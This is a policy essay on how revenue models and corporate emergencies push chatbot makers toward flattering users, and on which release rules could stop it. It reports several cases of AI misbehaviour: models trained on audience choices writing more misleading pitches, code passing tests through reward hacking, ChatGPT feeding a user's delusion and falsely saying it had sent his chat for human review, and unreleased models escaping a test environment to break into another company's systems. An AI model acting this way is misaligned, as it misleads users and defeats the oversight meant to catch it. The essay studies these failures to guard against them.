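| Source of revenue | What the company gains from more use | What favors honesty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Renewals, though each extra hour costs computing power | Users may cancel when they notice errors | Paid ChatGPT plans |
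| Advertising | More chances to show ads | Advertisers dislike scandal | Meta's apps |
| Companion apps | Stronger attachment, which is the product | Users may tire of constant agreement | Chai, Character.AI |
| Sales to firms | More paid use, if the work is good | Buyers can test accuracy | Anthropic's business customers |

Advertising has the most direct link to the time users spend. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to sustain use is to exploit people's desire "to be validated, to be affirmed". But Meta's early chatbots were strict partly because the company wanted to remain suitable for advertisers and for all ages. Chasing attention can also lead to legal costs years later. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches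 $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The case was about Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots.

Subscriptions are a weaker protection than they may seem. Someone who pays $20 a month pays nothing more for an extra hour of conversation. But suppose 10% of subscribers cancel each month, so that the average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $200. If emotional reliance cuts cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and pays $250, which is 25% more, even if nobody talks to the chatbot for longer. Ani's reported effect on X's premium subscriptions suggests that this incentive is real.

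When an AI company sells to firms, the person who pays for the model is not the person it flatters. A bank that buys a model to check contracts has reason to prefer one that points out mistakes. This arrangement protects less against flattery when a firm buys a chatbot to talk to its own customers, because the firm may also want them pleased.

Companies also combine these sources, and there are too few large developers to isolate the effect of any one source. Meta and Google both make most of their money from advertising, yet in 2025 they set different limits on romantic role-play. Meta set its rules after its chief executive complained that its chatbots were boring, which suggests that a company's leaders can matter as much as how it makes money.

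## Does commercial pressure always favour approval?

In March 2026, as OpenAI's code red over ChatGPT ended, the company's leaders told staff to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. OpenAI was still under pressure, now from Anthropic, and it wanted to win over developers and firms that need software to work. If competition can push a company toward accuracy, competition alone doesn't explain flattery. Much depends on which customers a company wants and what those customers can judge.

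### OpenAI turns to business customers

By February ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, but only a minority paid, and OpenAI's costs far exceeded its 2025 revenue of $20 billion, according to CTech's *Code red*. Anthropic had fewer products and sold them mainly to firms, which pay more for tools that measurably save work. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Fidji Simo told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) took OpenAI's shift towards coding and business customers as a sign of where the real money in AI is.

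OpenAI followed through, and by August it was winding down its Sora video app and Atlas browser and moving resources to Codex, its coding agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), which draws on a TIME interview. Altman admitted to "missteps" in product direction and in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. OpenAI's business revenue had passed its consumer revenue for the first time in July. Even so, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly above $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI.

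In December OpenAI's leaders treated the loss of ChatGPT users as the emergency, and in March they were just as worried about losing developers. The two orders called for different improvements. But none of the published remarks from March mentions rewards or flattery, so we can again only infer that OpenAI changed how it trained its models. The nearest thing to evidence is CTech's description of GPT-5.4 as optimized for business use, but OpenAI released that model on March 5, so most of the work on it must have come before the change of strategy.

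Hundreds of millions of people also went on using ChatGPT for advice and companionship. The August model was more accurate, as a business would want, but its emotional reliance score slipped, and in October the scores for teenagers fell sharply. OpenAI may have neglected lonely teenagers because it was trying to win business customers from Anthropic, but we can't tell from the scores why they fell. A company that turns to business customers may have less reason either to flatter its other users or to look after them.

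OpenAI did slow down for safety that summer, while it was behind. Some of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until it had better safeguards. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman told TIME. The pause shows that a company under pressure doesn't always put speed first. But a break-in at another company is harder to overlook than flattery, which users who enjoy it are unlikely to report.

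### What do business buyers reward?

The argument that businesses reward accuracy depends mostly on their being able to check the work. A firm that buys a coding tool can run the code, and a wrong answer will show up as a crash, a failed test or a repair bill. A manager at the same firm who asks for an opinion on a strategy has no such test, and may enjoy agreement as much as anyone else. The person who signs the contract may also never use the tool and may judge it by a polished demonstration.

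Even a test measures only part of what the buyer needs. If a firm accepts any program that passes its 50 automated tests, a model trained to pass them could learn to write code that handles those 50 cases and fails on the next customer's order. That would be reward hacking, like the chatbot that said goodbye to collect hearts, except that the model would be passing a test instead of pleasing a person. Business customers therefore favour accuracy only in what they check.

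Some businesses also buy a model to win other people's approval. A retailer that uses AI to write advertisements wants them to sell its products, and an exaggerated advertisement mostly harms the shopper.

### Moloch's Bargain

Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, are trained to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians, and social media posts about real news articles. The title of their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, alludes to a 2014 essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

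For each product, the model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers, each with a different personality, who read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' thoughts. Afterwards, each trained model competed with the original model on new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. The other two tasks worked the same way.

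The table gives the results for the second version. A model no better than its original self would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
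| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six rows, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained Qwen or Llama model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. Both models also used more populist language and encouraged more unsafe behavior.

Some of these differences are tiny. The test set had 1,024 products, so if Qwen wrote one pitch for each, its misleading pitches rose from about nine to 13, which could easily be chance. The rise in its misleading social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is more convincing. Llama's social media posts, by contrast, won more attention while spreading less disinformation. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because its figures for sales and elections pair a gain from one model or training method with harm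 from another.

Most of the trained Llama's success must have come from something other than deception, although the word "bargain" suggests otherwise. Only 2.6% of its sales pitches were misleading. Even if every one of those had won its contest, instead of the usual half, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to its win rate (2.6% × 50%), and the actual gain was 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, a company could have thrown out the misleading pitches and kept most of the benefit. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, but the experiment didn't test whether false claims or livelier writing drew them.

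El and Zou also did not vary the amount of competition. During training, the audience chose only between two drafts from the same model, much as ChatGPT's users had chosen between drafts from GPT-4o. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimizing for an audience's choices can make a model less honest, but it can't establish that a company with five rivals will go further than a company with one.

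### When competition rewards honesty

The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not check a claim. None of them received the watch case, found that it was made of something other than what the pitch claimed, and left a bad review. The usual economic argument that commercial pressure favours honesty depends on those steps. If customers discover that a seller has misled them and can go elsewhere, the seller loses their future business, so honesty is more profitable.

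The earlier subscription example, with a price of $20 a month and 10% of users canceling each month, can show when this works. Let b be the fall in monthly cancellations because people enjoy flattery, and d the extra share who leave each month because flattery has misled them and they know it. Then

average payment = $20 / (10% − b + d)

If b is 2% and d is 3%, flattery lowers the average payment from $200 to $182, so the company would earn more by being frank. Flattery raises the average payment when b is larger than d.

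More competition can raise both b and d. If there were only one chatbot, a user who had received bad advice would have nowhere else to go, and d would be close to zero. A good rival gives that user an alternative, but it also gives one to a user who finds a frank chatbot unpleasant, which raises b. This happened to OpenAI in August 2025, when a "colder persona" provoked a backlash that forced it to bring back GPT-4o, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

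Competition therefore strengthens whichever preference users can act on. This simple model leaves out price, advertising and the harm that flattery does to people who never notice it, but it helps specify when each prediction should hold.

| Question | Competition favors honesty if | Competition favors approval if |
|---|---|---|
| Can customers check the answer? | Yes, soon and cheaply, as with code that fails to run | Late or never, as with a verdict on a quarrel |
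| Who is harmed by a bad answer? | The customer who pays | A partner, a shopper or the public |
| Do customers come back? | Often, and they remember mistakes | It's a single sale or vote |
| When does the company pay for the harm? | Before it chooses its next model | Years later |

Personal advice meets few of the conditions under which commercial pressure favours honesty. A programmer usually finds out about a mistake the same day, but Claude's users tended to rate risky conversations poorly only when they had acted on the advice and there were signs of harm.

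### Why the costs of flattery arrive late

The April 2025 update brought OpenAI ridicule and an embarrassing withdrawal within days, even though the same model had just won an A/B test. Such tests can be short, and Meta's tests of its characters lasted only a week. Users can enjoy flattery from the first answer, but a failed business or a broken friendship that results from it may come long after the test ends.

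Suppose a flattering model immediately cuts monthly cancellations from 10% to 8%. From the fourth month, users start to discover that they have followed bad advice, and cancellations rise to 12%.

| Time since the start | Users left with the frank model | Users left with the flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 92% |
| 3 months | 73% | 78% |
| 6 months | 53% | 53% |
| 12 months | 28% | 25% |

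A company that ran a three-month test would choose the wrong model, and by then it might have released two more. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows how many users leave for such reasons or how long they take to leave.

A longer test would still miss some losses, because a scandal affects both groups. If newspapers report that ChatGPT congratulated someone for stopping their medication, users who had the older, safer version may cancel at the same rate as those who had the new one, and the A/B test would show no difference. The test would also miss legal settlements, because the company pays them as a whole and they don't appear on the dashboard for any one candidate model.

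Legal costs are also slow to arrive, so executives can take credit for growth and leave their successors to deal with the costs. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company agreed to settle her case and four others in 2026, according to a CNN report published by Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). By October 2026, both founders had gone back to Google, and Karandeep Anand, whom the company had hired as chief executive partly to improve its reputation on safety, had left for Disney. At OpenAI, Simo and Lightcap, who had publicly defended the code red, were gone by August 2026.

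The evidence that flattery drives away many users is weak. ChatGPT grew from 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to 900 million the following February, after the mockery in April and while bereaved families were suing OpenAI. It might have grown faster with a better reputation, but any loss of trust did not stop its growth. The threat of lawsuits and new laws may therefore do more to discourage flattery than the threat of losing customers.

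### What bankrupted Character.AI?

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters or with versions of famous ones. It had the kind of use that other companies want. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that its 20 million monthly users chatted for an average of 80 minutes a day, longer than people spent on Instagram. Most were Generation Z or younger.

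In October 2025, after several lawsuits, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then lower the limit while introducing age checks. Child safety advocates praised the ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described doubts about the age checks and concerns about harms the ban would not address. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allowed it to keep operating while it looked for a buyer.

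The company's efforts to protect children may not explain its failure. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which could cover almost any cause. The figures in a court declaration by its last chief executive, Colin Adams, are more informative. The news site 404 Media reported them, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes them.

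The company spent an average of $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it was already losing a lot of money before it restricted anyone. With 20 million users, its best month brought in about 27 cents per user, while computing in 2025 cost about 50 cents per user. The user count and the revenue may come from different months, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

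A rough calculation can also limit how much the ban and the lawsuits contributed to the company's losses. From January through August 2026, computing cost about $7.0 million a month and employees about $2.5 million. If the company had matched its best month for revenue every month and had no legal bills, it would still have lost about $4.2 million a month, or about half of the $8–9 million it actually lost in August. The ban, the lawsuits, lost sales and all other expenses together account for the rest, and the published figures don't separate them.

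According to Character.AI's bankruptcy filings, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). Disney's $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property would have covered less than three months of losses (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money too, but they could keep raising more, and Google and Meta could fund their chatbots from advertising.

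The ban may even have saved money in the short run. Every conversation uses computing power, so a teenager who chats for hours without paying costs the company money. Computing costs did fall after the ban, but the company had also switched to cheaper chips and begun adapting other developers' open models instead of building its own, so the fall can't be credited to the ban alone.

Many adults were angry for other reasons. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of Reddit posts complaining about advertisements, limits on free use, content filters, age checks and the replacement of popular models with one called PipSqueak 2. "I'm no longer addicted, I guess," one user wrote. The company added the filters and age checks for safety, but it introduced the advertisements, the usage limits and probably the cheaper models because it was short of money. Since users left over all of these at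 once, no one can tell from their departures how many would have left over the safety measures alone.

The number of users doesn't settle the question either. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in a notice they filed with the bankruptcy court two days after the company's petition. If that number was current, the ban had hardly reduced the total. But it matches the company's figure from when Anand was in charge, so the states may have repeated an old one. Revenue for the weeks just before and after November 25, 2025, would be more useful, because the company did not introduce in-app purchases until early 2026.

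Character.AI built its audience first and imposed the ban later, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so it wasn't a test of restraint from the start either. Its bankruptcy is better evidence that engagement alone doesn't make a business. People spent over an hour a day with its characters, and the company still couldn't earn enough from that use to run them. For a company in that position, a more addictive chatbot would mainly have meant higher computing bills.

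### Emergencies or ordinary growth metrics?

If companies pursue approval because they measure growth every day, an emergency may only speed up what they were already doing. OpenAI's record offers considerable support for this explanation. Both HH and the first warmer version of GPT-5 came out before the October code orange, and emotional reliance scores later fell at ordinary releases.

OpenAI's internal labels also make emergencies look more distinct than they were. In the March meeting, Simo told staff, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red," but doubted that it made sense to declare codes for everything. A count of official codes would miss one of the company's most urgent changes of direction. Leaders' wishes can spread without a memo, too. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that some employees had a private chat jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", because they often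 learned of Altman's plans from social media.

Financial targets keep up the pressure between declared emergencies. In April 2026 investors were arguing over a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its internal targets. Munster, whose investment firm owns part of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the report left it unclear whether the company had missed its real projections or only more ambitious "stretch" goals. He was not worried, partly because he expected Codex to bring in more revenue. Missing either kind of target can still make managers impatient.

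But the two explanations overlap, because managers often give staff a metric when they declare an emergency. The October and December alarms came with goals for daily users and LM Arena, which gave engineers an obvious reason to make ChatGPT more pleasing. The March push for better coding tools and more business customers was just as urgent but gave them no such reason. Urgency affects how hard people work toward a goal, but whether flattery helps them reach it depends on the metric.

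An emergency can still do harm of its own if it leads a company to overrule employees who want more time. Without the code red, the employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 might have succeeded, though nobody knows whether the delay would have made the model safer.

The two explanations make different predictions. If daily metrics are mainly responsible, a model should become more sycophantic gradually, with or without an emergency, until someone tests for it and pushes back. If emergencies are mainly responsible, sycophancy should jump in the releases that follow an alarm over lost consumers, but not in those that follow an alarm over lost developers. Outsiders could check this by asking every version of ChatGPT the same questions, including the versions released between alarms. However, they would need to test many releases to distinguish the explanations, and companies often retire old versions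 before anyone has finished testing them.

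## Which company rules could protect safety targets?

A company can decide in advance what it won't sacrifice for users' approval, whether the pressure to please them comes in bursts or every day. OpenAI made several such commitments in May 2025, after releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o because users had liked it in tests. Most of these commitments left the company a lot of discretion.

### The promises of May 2025

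In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on rough measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain even subtle updates and their known limitations.

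Nearly 17 months later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about the model's behavior, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized actions. This is the best public evidence that staff can stop a launch over how a model behaves. But OpenAI has not announced a delay over flattery. A flattering chatbot pleases the people it misleads, so it is less likely to cause an immediate scandal than an agent that enters a government website without permission.

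A poor score doesn't seem to block a launch by itself. OpenAI released its August 2026 update to ChatGPT despite the drop in its self-harm test score, and its October update despite the lower emotional reliance scores for teenagers. The experiments with real users that it cited in August were better evidence than the A/B test that favored HH, because they measured harmful responses as well as what users liked. But OpenAI had promised to take bad proxy measurements seriously even when live tests looked good, and in August it relied on the live tests. It never specified how far a score must fall to stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke the promise.

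OpenAI has a mixed record on its other promises. Its release notes now cover small changes of tone, but the notes on shorter thinking times included no measure of any loss of accuracy. OpenAI may test for sycophancy before every release, but outsiders cannot confirm this because it does not regularly publish scores. They also cannot tell how much weight the company now gives to expert testers' opinions.

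### Written goals

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy did not stop HH. OpenAI conceded afterwards that stating goals "isn't enough on its own" and that the goals need strong tests behind them. The Spec describes only how a model should behave, so it does not govern managers' decisions about which model to release or what growth to ask for.

OpenAI's statements about its aims leave a similar gap. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) repeated that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks. The growth goal that Turley reportedly set two months later doesn't strictly conflict with that statement, because it concerned daily visits. A firmer commitment would list the metrics that leaders may set as targets and those that staff may only monitor.

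OpenAI said in the same August post that parts of a model's safety training can degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards. A launch test that checks only single answers would miss this failure.

### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on well-being on October 14, 2025. Its members advise on matters such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, and they helped word alerts to parents, but they don't approve releases. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* listed eight members at launch, some of them from Stanford and Oxford. A later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six, none from either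 university.

The limits of an advisory role became clear almost immediately with OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors. Altman announced the erotic mode within hours of the council's introduction. In January 2026, after OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead, the members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. They feared that the mode would make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use the service each week.

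The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI shelved the mode in March after employees and investors raised concerns. The council may have influenced those employees and investors, but it could not have stopped the launch by itself.

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger body. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee, which belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, may halt a release even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the for-profit company's board but may not sit on it. On safety and security issues, that company's directors must consider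 only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

The committee therefore had the power to delay GPT-5.2 when Altman declared the code red five weeks later. Nothing public suggests that it considered doing so. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's manner counts as a safety issue, though OpenAI's promise to make personal advice a larger part of its safety work is an argument that it should. OpenAI's overview of its safeguards, *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), lists three internal governance bodies only by their initials and doesn't make clear which of them would approve a warmer persona.

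Below board level, OpenAI has moved oversight of its models closer to the people who build them. In September 2025 it put the Model Behavior team, which had raised doubts about HH, inside the group responsible for post-training. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, and that Heidecke left. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that specialists in each risk all reported to Jain.

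There is a good argument for merging safety and research teams. Researchers choose the rewards, so a safety specialist working beside them can object while the model is still in training, whereas a separate team may see it only when launch is near. But a leader responsible for both progress and safety has to settle conflicts between them alone, and may find it hard to hold back a model that their own staff spent months building.

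### How stricter rules would have fared

The release of HH in April 2025 and the launch of GPT-5.2 during that December's code red offer a rough test of other rules. The results for December are less certain because outsiders don't know why some employees wanted more time or whether Altman's memo changed any reward.

| Rule | Would it have changed April? | Would it have changed December? |
|---|---|---|
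| A floor on safety scores | Only with a sycophancy test, which OpenAI's launch process lacked | Only if GPT-5.2 scored below it |
| A cap on the weight of user signals | Possibly, if it covered all of them together | It would have limited how staff could follow the memo |
| A veto for a team not judged on growth | Probably | Only if the employees who wanted a delay held it |
| A record of changes to rewards | Possibly, by exposing their combined effect | Probably not, but it would show what changed |
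| Signals of long-term benefit | Probably not, because they take weeks | No, because GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo |
| A ban on loosening launch gates in emergencies | No, because OpenAI had declared no emergency | Only if OpenAI loosened one |

### A floor in place of a weighted sum

In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the frank answer scored 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, and the flattering one scored 0.6 and 0.9. When a company adds up weighted scores, high approval can make up for low quality. A company can prevent this by setting a minimum quality score. If it rejects every answer that scores below 0.75 on quality before comparing the totals, it rejects the flattering answer regardless of its approval score.

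| Weight on approval | Total for the frank answer | Total for the flattering answer | Winner without a floor | Winner with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Frank | Frank |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.23 | Flattering | Frank |
| 5 | 3.30 | 5.10 | Flattering | Frank |

With the floor in place, the frank answer wins whatever weight approval gets, so a manager can't bring back the flattering answer by ordering more attention to user signals. Approval can still help choose among answers above the floor. If a kinder version of the frank answer scored 0.8 on quality and 0.7 on approval, it would beat the blunt version whenever approval had any weight. The company could keep making its chatbot more pleasant, as long as the answers stayed sound.

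In *Position*, a paper that argues for chatbots optimized for well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that training treat helpfulness, support and truthfulness as separate targets, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. They don't propose any numbers.

A floor on the average score is weaker than a floor on each answer. If honest answers to this prompt score 0.8 and flattering ones score 0.6, a model can flatter in a quarter of its answers and still average 0.75. A floor on the average over all prompts is weaker still. If requests for personal advice made up 5% of traffic, a model could flatter every one of those users and still average 0.79, provided it scored 0.8 on everything else. A useful floor therefore has to apply separately to the subjects where flattery does the most harm, and to vulnerable users.

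A company can also apply the floor to a whole model's test scores when deciding whether to launch it. The limit is hard to choose. GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5% of the time on the test in GPT-5's system card, so a 10% limit would have ruled out a version that OpenAI was already offering to the public. A company would probably have to start near its current model's score and tighten the limit with each release.

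### How a floor fails

A floor protects quality only as the company measures it. Suppose a grader who knows little about business gives the flattering answer a quality score of 0.75, which is 0.15 too high. The answer now passes the floor, and its total is 0.75 + 0.9w, against 0.8 + 0.5w for the frank answer. It wins at any weight above 0.125, whereas with the correct score it would need a weight above 0.5. Training makes such errors more likely to matter, because it steers the model toward answers that the grader overrates. When Williams and colleagues filtered out the harmful conversations that a judge could recognize, their models learned harmful behavior from the ones it missed.

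Outside testing can catch some errors of this kind. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) describes faults that such testing found in ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. A company that relied only on its own scores might have learned of these faults much later.

Leaders may also lower the floor. If they move it from 0.75 to 0.6, the flattering answer passes and wins again at a weight of 0.7. They can say the old floor was badly calibrated, which will sometimes be true, without admitting that they care less about honesty.

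OpenAI's October 2026 scores show how difficult it can be to enforce a floor on safety scores. If the company had set a floor of 0.9 for emotional reliance among teenagers, the new version of Sol would have failed with a score of 0.770. OpenAI argued that the test overreacted to nicknames. The floor would have protected nobody if the company could reject the test after seeing the result, but if it could never correct a test, a faulty grader might hold up a harmless model for months. A reasonable compromise is to block the release until people who didn't build the model have regraded the failed answers, and to apply any change in the floor only to later models.

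### Caps and records

A cap on the weight of user signals is simpler than a floor because the company doesn't need to define good quality, but it offers less protection. A cap of 0.4 would keep the frank answer ahead on the business plan, where the tipping point is 0.5. On a more emotional prompt, where flattery led by 0.8 on approval, the tipping point would be 0.25, so the flattering answer would score higher at 0.4.

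Engineers could also get around the cap by lowering the weight on quality. If they left approval at 0.4 but halved the weight on quality to 0.5, the flattering answer would beat the frank one by 0.66 to 0.60. OpenAI described this kind of shift when it explained the events of April, saying that several changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. A cap should therefore limit approval's share of the total weight, and count thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and return visits together. Even then, managers could choose among finished models by how many users come back.

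A written record of every change to the rewards might have helped in April, even though it would not forbid anything. With a running total of how far the changes favored user approval, engineers could have seen that the combined model needed a test for flattery. The record would also have to include changes to the system prompt, the training data and the method for choosing a release, because each can have the same effect as a new reward weight.

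An auditor could also use such a record to settle the main uncertainty about December, which is whether "better use of user signals" meant cleaner data or giving those signals more weight. OpenAI would not have to publish the record, so rivals could not use it to copy its methods. The work seems feasible, since staff traced the goblins to a single reward.

Anderson and colleagues ask for more openness than this. They want companies to disclose whether each chatbot mode is optimized for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want companies to rerun the same tests after every major update so that users can see whether the model has become more affirming. The public would learn much more than it now does from OpenAI, and companies would not have to release any model weights.

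### A veto for people not judged on growth

A veto for the Model Behavior team would have had the best chance of stopping HH, because the team had noticed something wrong before the launch. OpenAI described the team's concern as a vague impression, while employees remembered a clearer diagnosis. If OpenAI's description is right, the veto might still have failed, because people hesitate to block a popular update over an impression.

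Leaders would also be tempted to remove the veto. Suppose a company prepares 50 updates, of which five are too flattering. A good team catches four of the five but also wrongly blocks 10% of the other 45, or about four or five. Roughly half of its vetoes are mistakes. Managers will remember the needless delays, but the company's figures won't show the harm the team prevented. These numbers are invented, but any team that judges subtle faults will sometimes block good updates.

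The company could limit the downside of a veto by making it trigger only a short period of further testing. After that, only the Safety and Security Committee could approve the release, and it would have to give its reasons in writing. For this to work, the pay and promotions of the team with the veto must not depend on user numbers. The team should also see system prompt changes and minor updates, since a committee that reviewed only major launches would have missed HH.

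### Measuring whether people benefit

Floors, caps and vetoes restrain the pursuit of approval, but Anderson and colleagues want to change what companies pursue. They argue that users' immediate preferences are a good training target for coding or summaries but a poor one for advice about someone's life. If a user keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything, the reply "They're probably just busy" may be fine once. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but rating each answer separately would not penalize the repetition.

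They describe three kinds of longer-term signal. The first, which takes the fewest resources, scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective or keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The second takes more resources and uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations, preferring those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity.

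A company with a large chatbot could easily survey enough users to check whether a new model's advice leads to more regret. Suppose that a month after following a model's advice, 5% of the old model's users regret it and 7% of the new model's users do. The company would need about 2,200 replies for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 2% of users answered, it would need to survey about 110,000 people per model, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

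Time is a bigger obstacle. Survey results that take a month could not have informed the decision on HH unless OpenAI had postponed it, and a company in a hurry would probably skip the surveys. They might have been more useful after the rollback, since GPT-4o remained the default for over three months, long enough for follow-up surveys to reveal slower harm. But surveys, like thumbs clicks, can miss harm to people who still believe what a flattering chatbot told them, because those people have nothing to regret. The company would also have to check whether their beliefs were accurate.

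Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode alongside the default chatbot. In it, users would choose a role for the chatbot: a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks along with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would explain its objections briefly, and the user could overrule it. This design is their response to critics who fear that a moralizing chatbot would drive people away. They answer the objection that follow-ups invade privacy by saying that participation should be voluntary and data collection minimal. They acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people even when they are free to choose.

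Making the coach optional avoids much paternalism but limits protection, because people who most enjoy being told they are right have the least reason to choose it. OpenAI could have offered such a mode in April 2025 and still released HH to everyone else.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and one user, Allan Brooks, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. His experience dates from May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, the chatbot claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do.

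Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly. This test would suit a safety floor well because the company knows which features exist, so it can grade the answers far more reliably than it can grade flattery.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he wrote again, they suggested clicking thumbs down on bad answers, which would have reduced his detailed report of psychological harm to one click among millions. Adler urges companies to staff their support teams properly, and notes that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. If a company counted such flags and serious complaints for each model version, its release team would have a measure of harm to consider alongside return visits.

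### What should an emergency be allowed to change?

A company could also forbid its leaders to skip tests, lower safety floors or raise the cap on user approval during a code red. The rule should still let staff tighten safeguards immediately. A ban on all changes would have delayed OpenAI's stopgap change to the system prompt in April 2025.

The rule shouldn't depend on a declared emergency either, because leaders could avoid the label, as OpenAI's did in March 2026. A fixed waiting period would be harder to avoid. If any loosening of a launch gate took effect only after 30 days, a change Altman ordered on December 1 could not have helped GPT-5.2 launch on December 11, and leaders might have reconsidered by January. A waiting period would not have stopped HH, however, because that model passed the gates OpenAI already had.

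### Would restraint only help rivals?

The main objection to all of these rules is that a company adopting them alone will lose users to less careful competitors. Its users could then end up worse off than if it had done nothing, but only if the competitors are much worse or a great many users leave.

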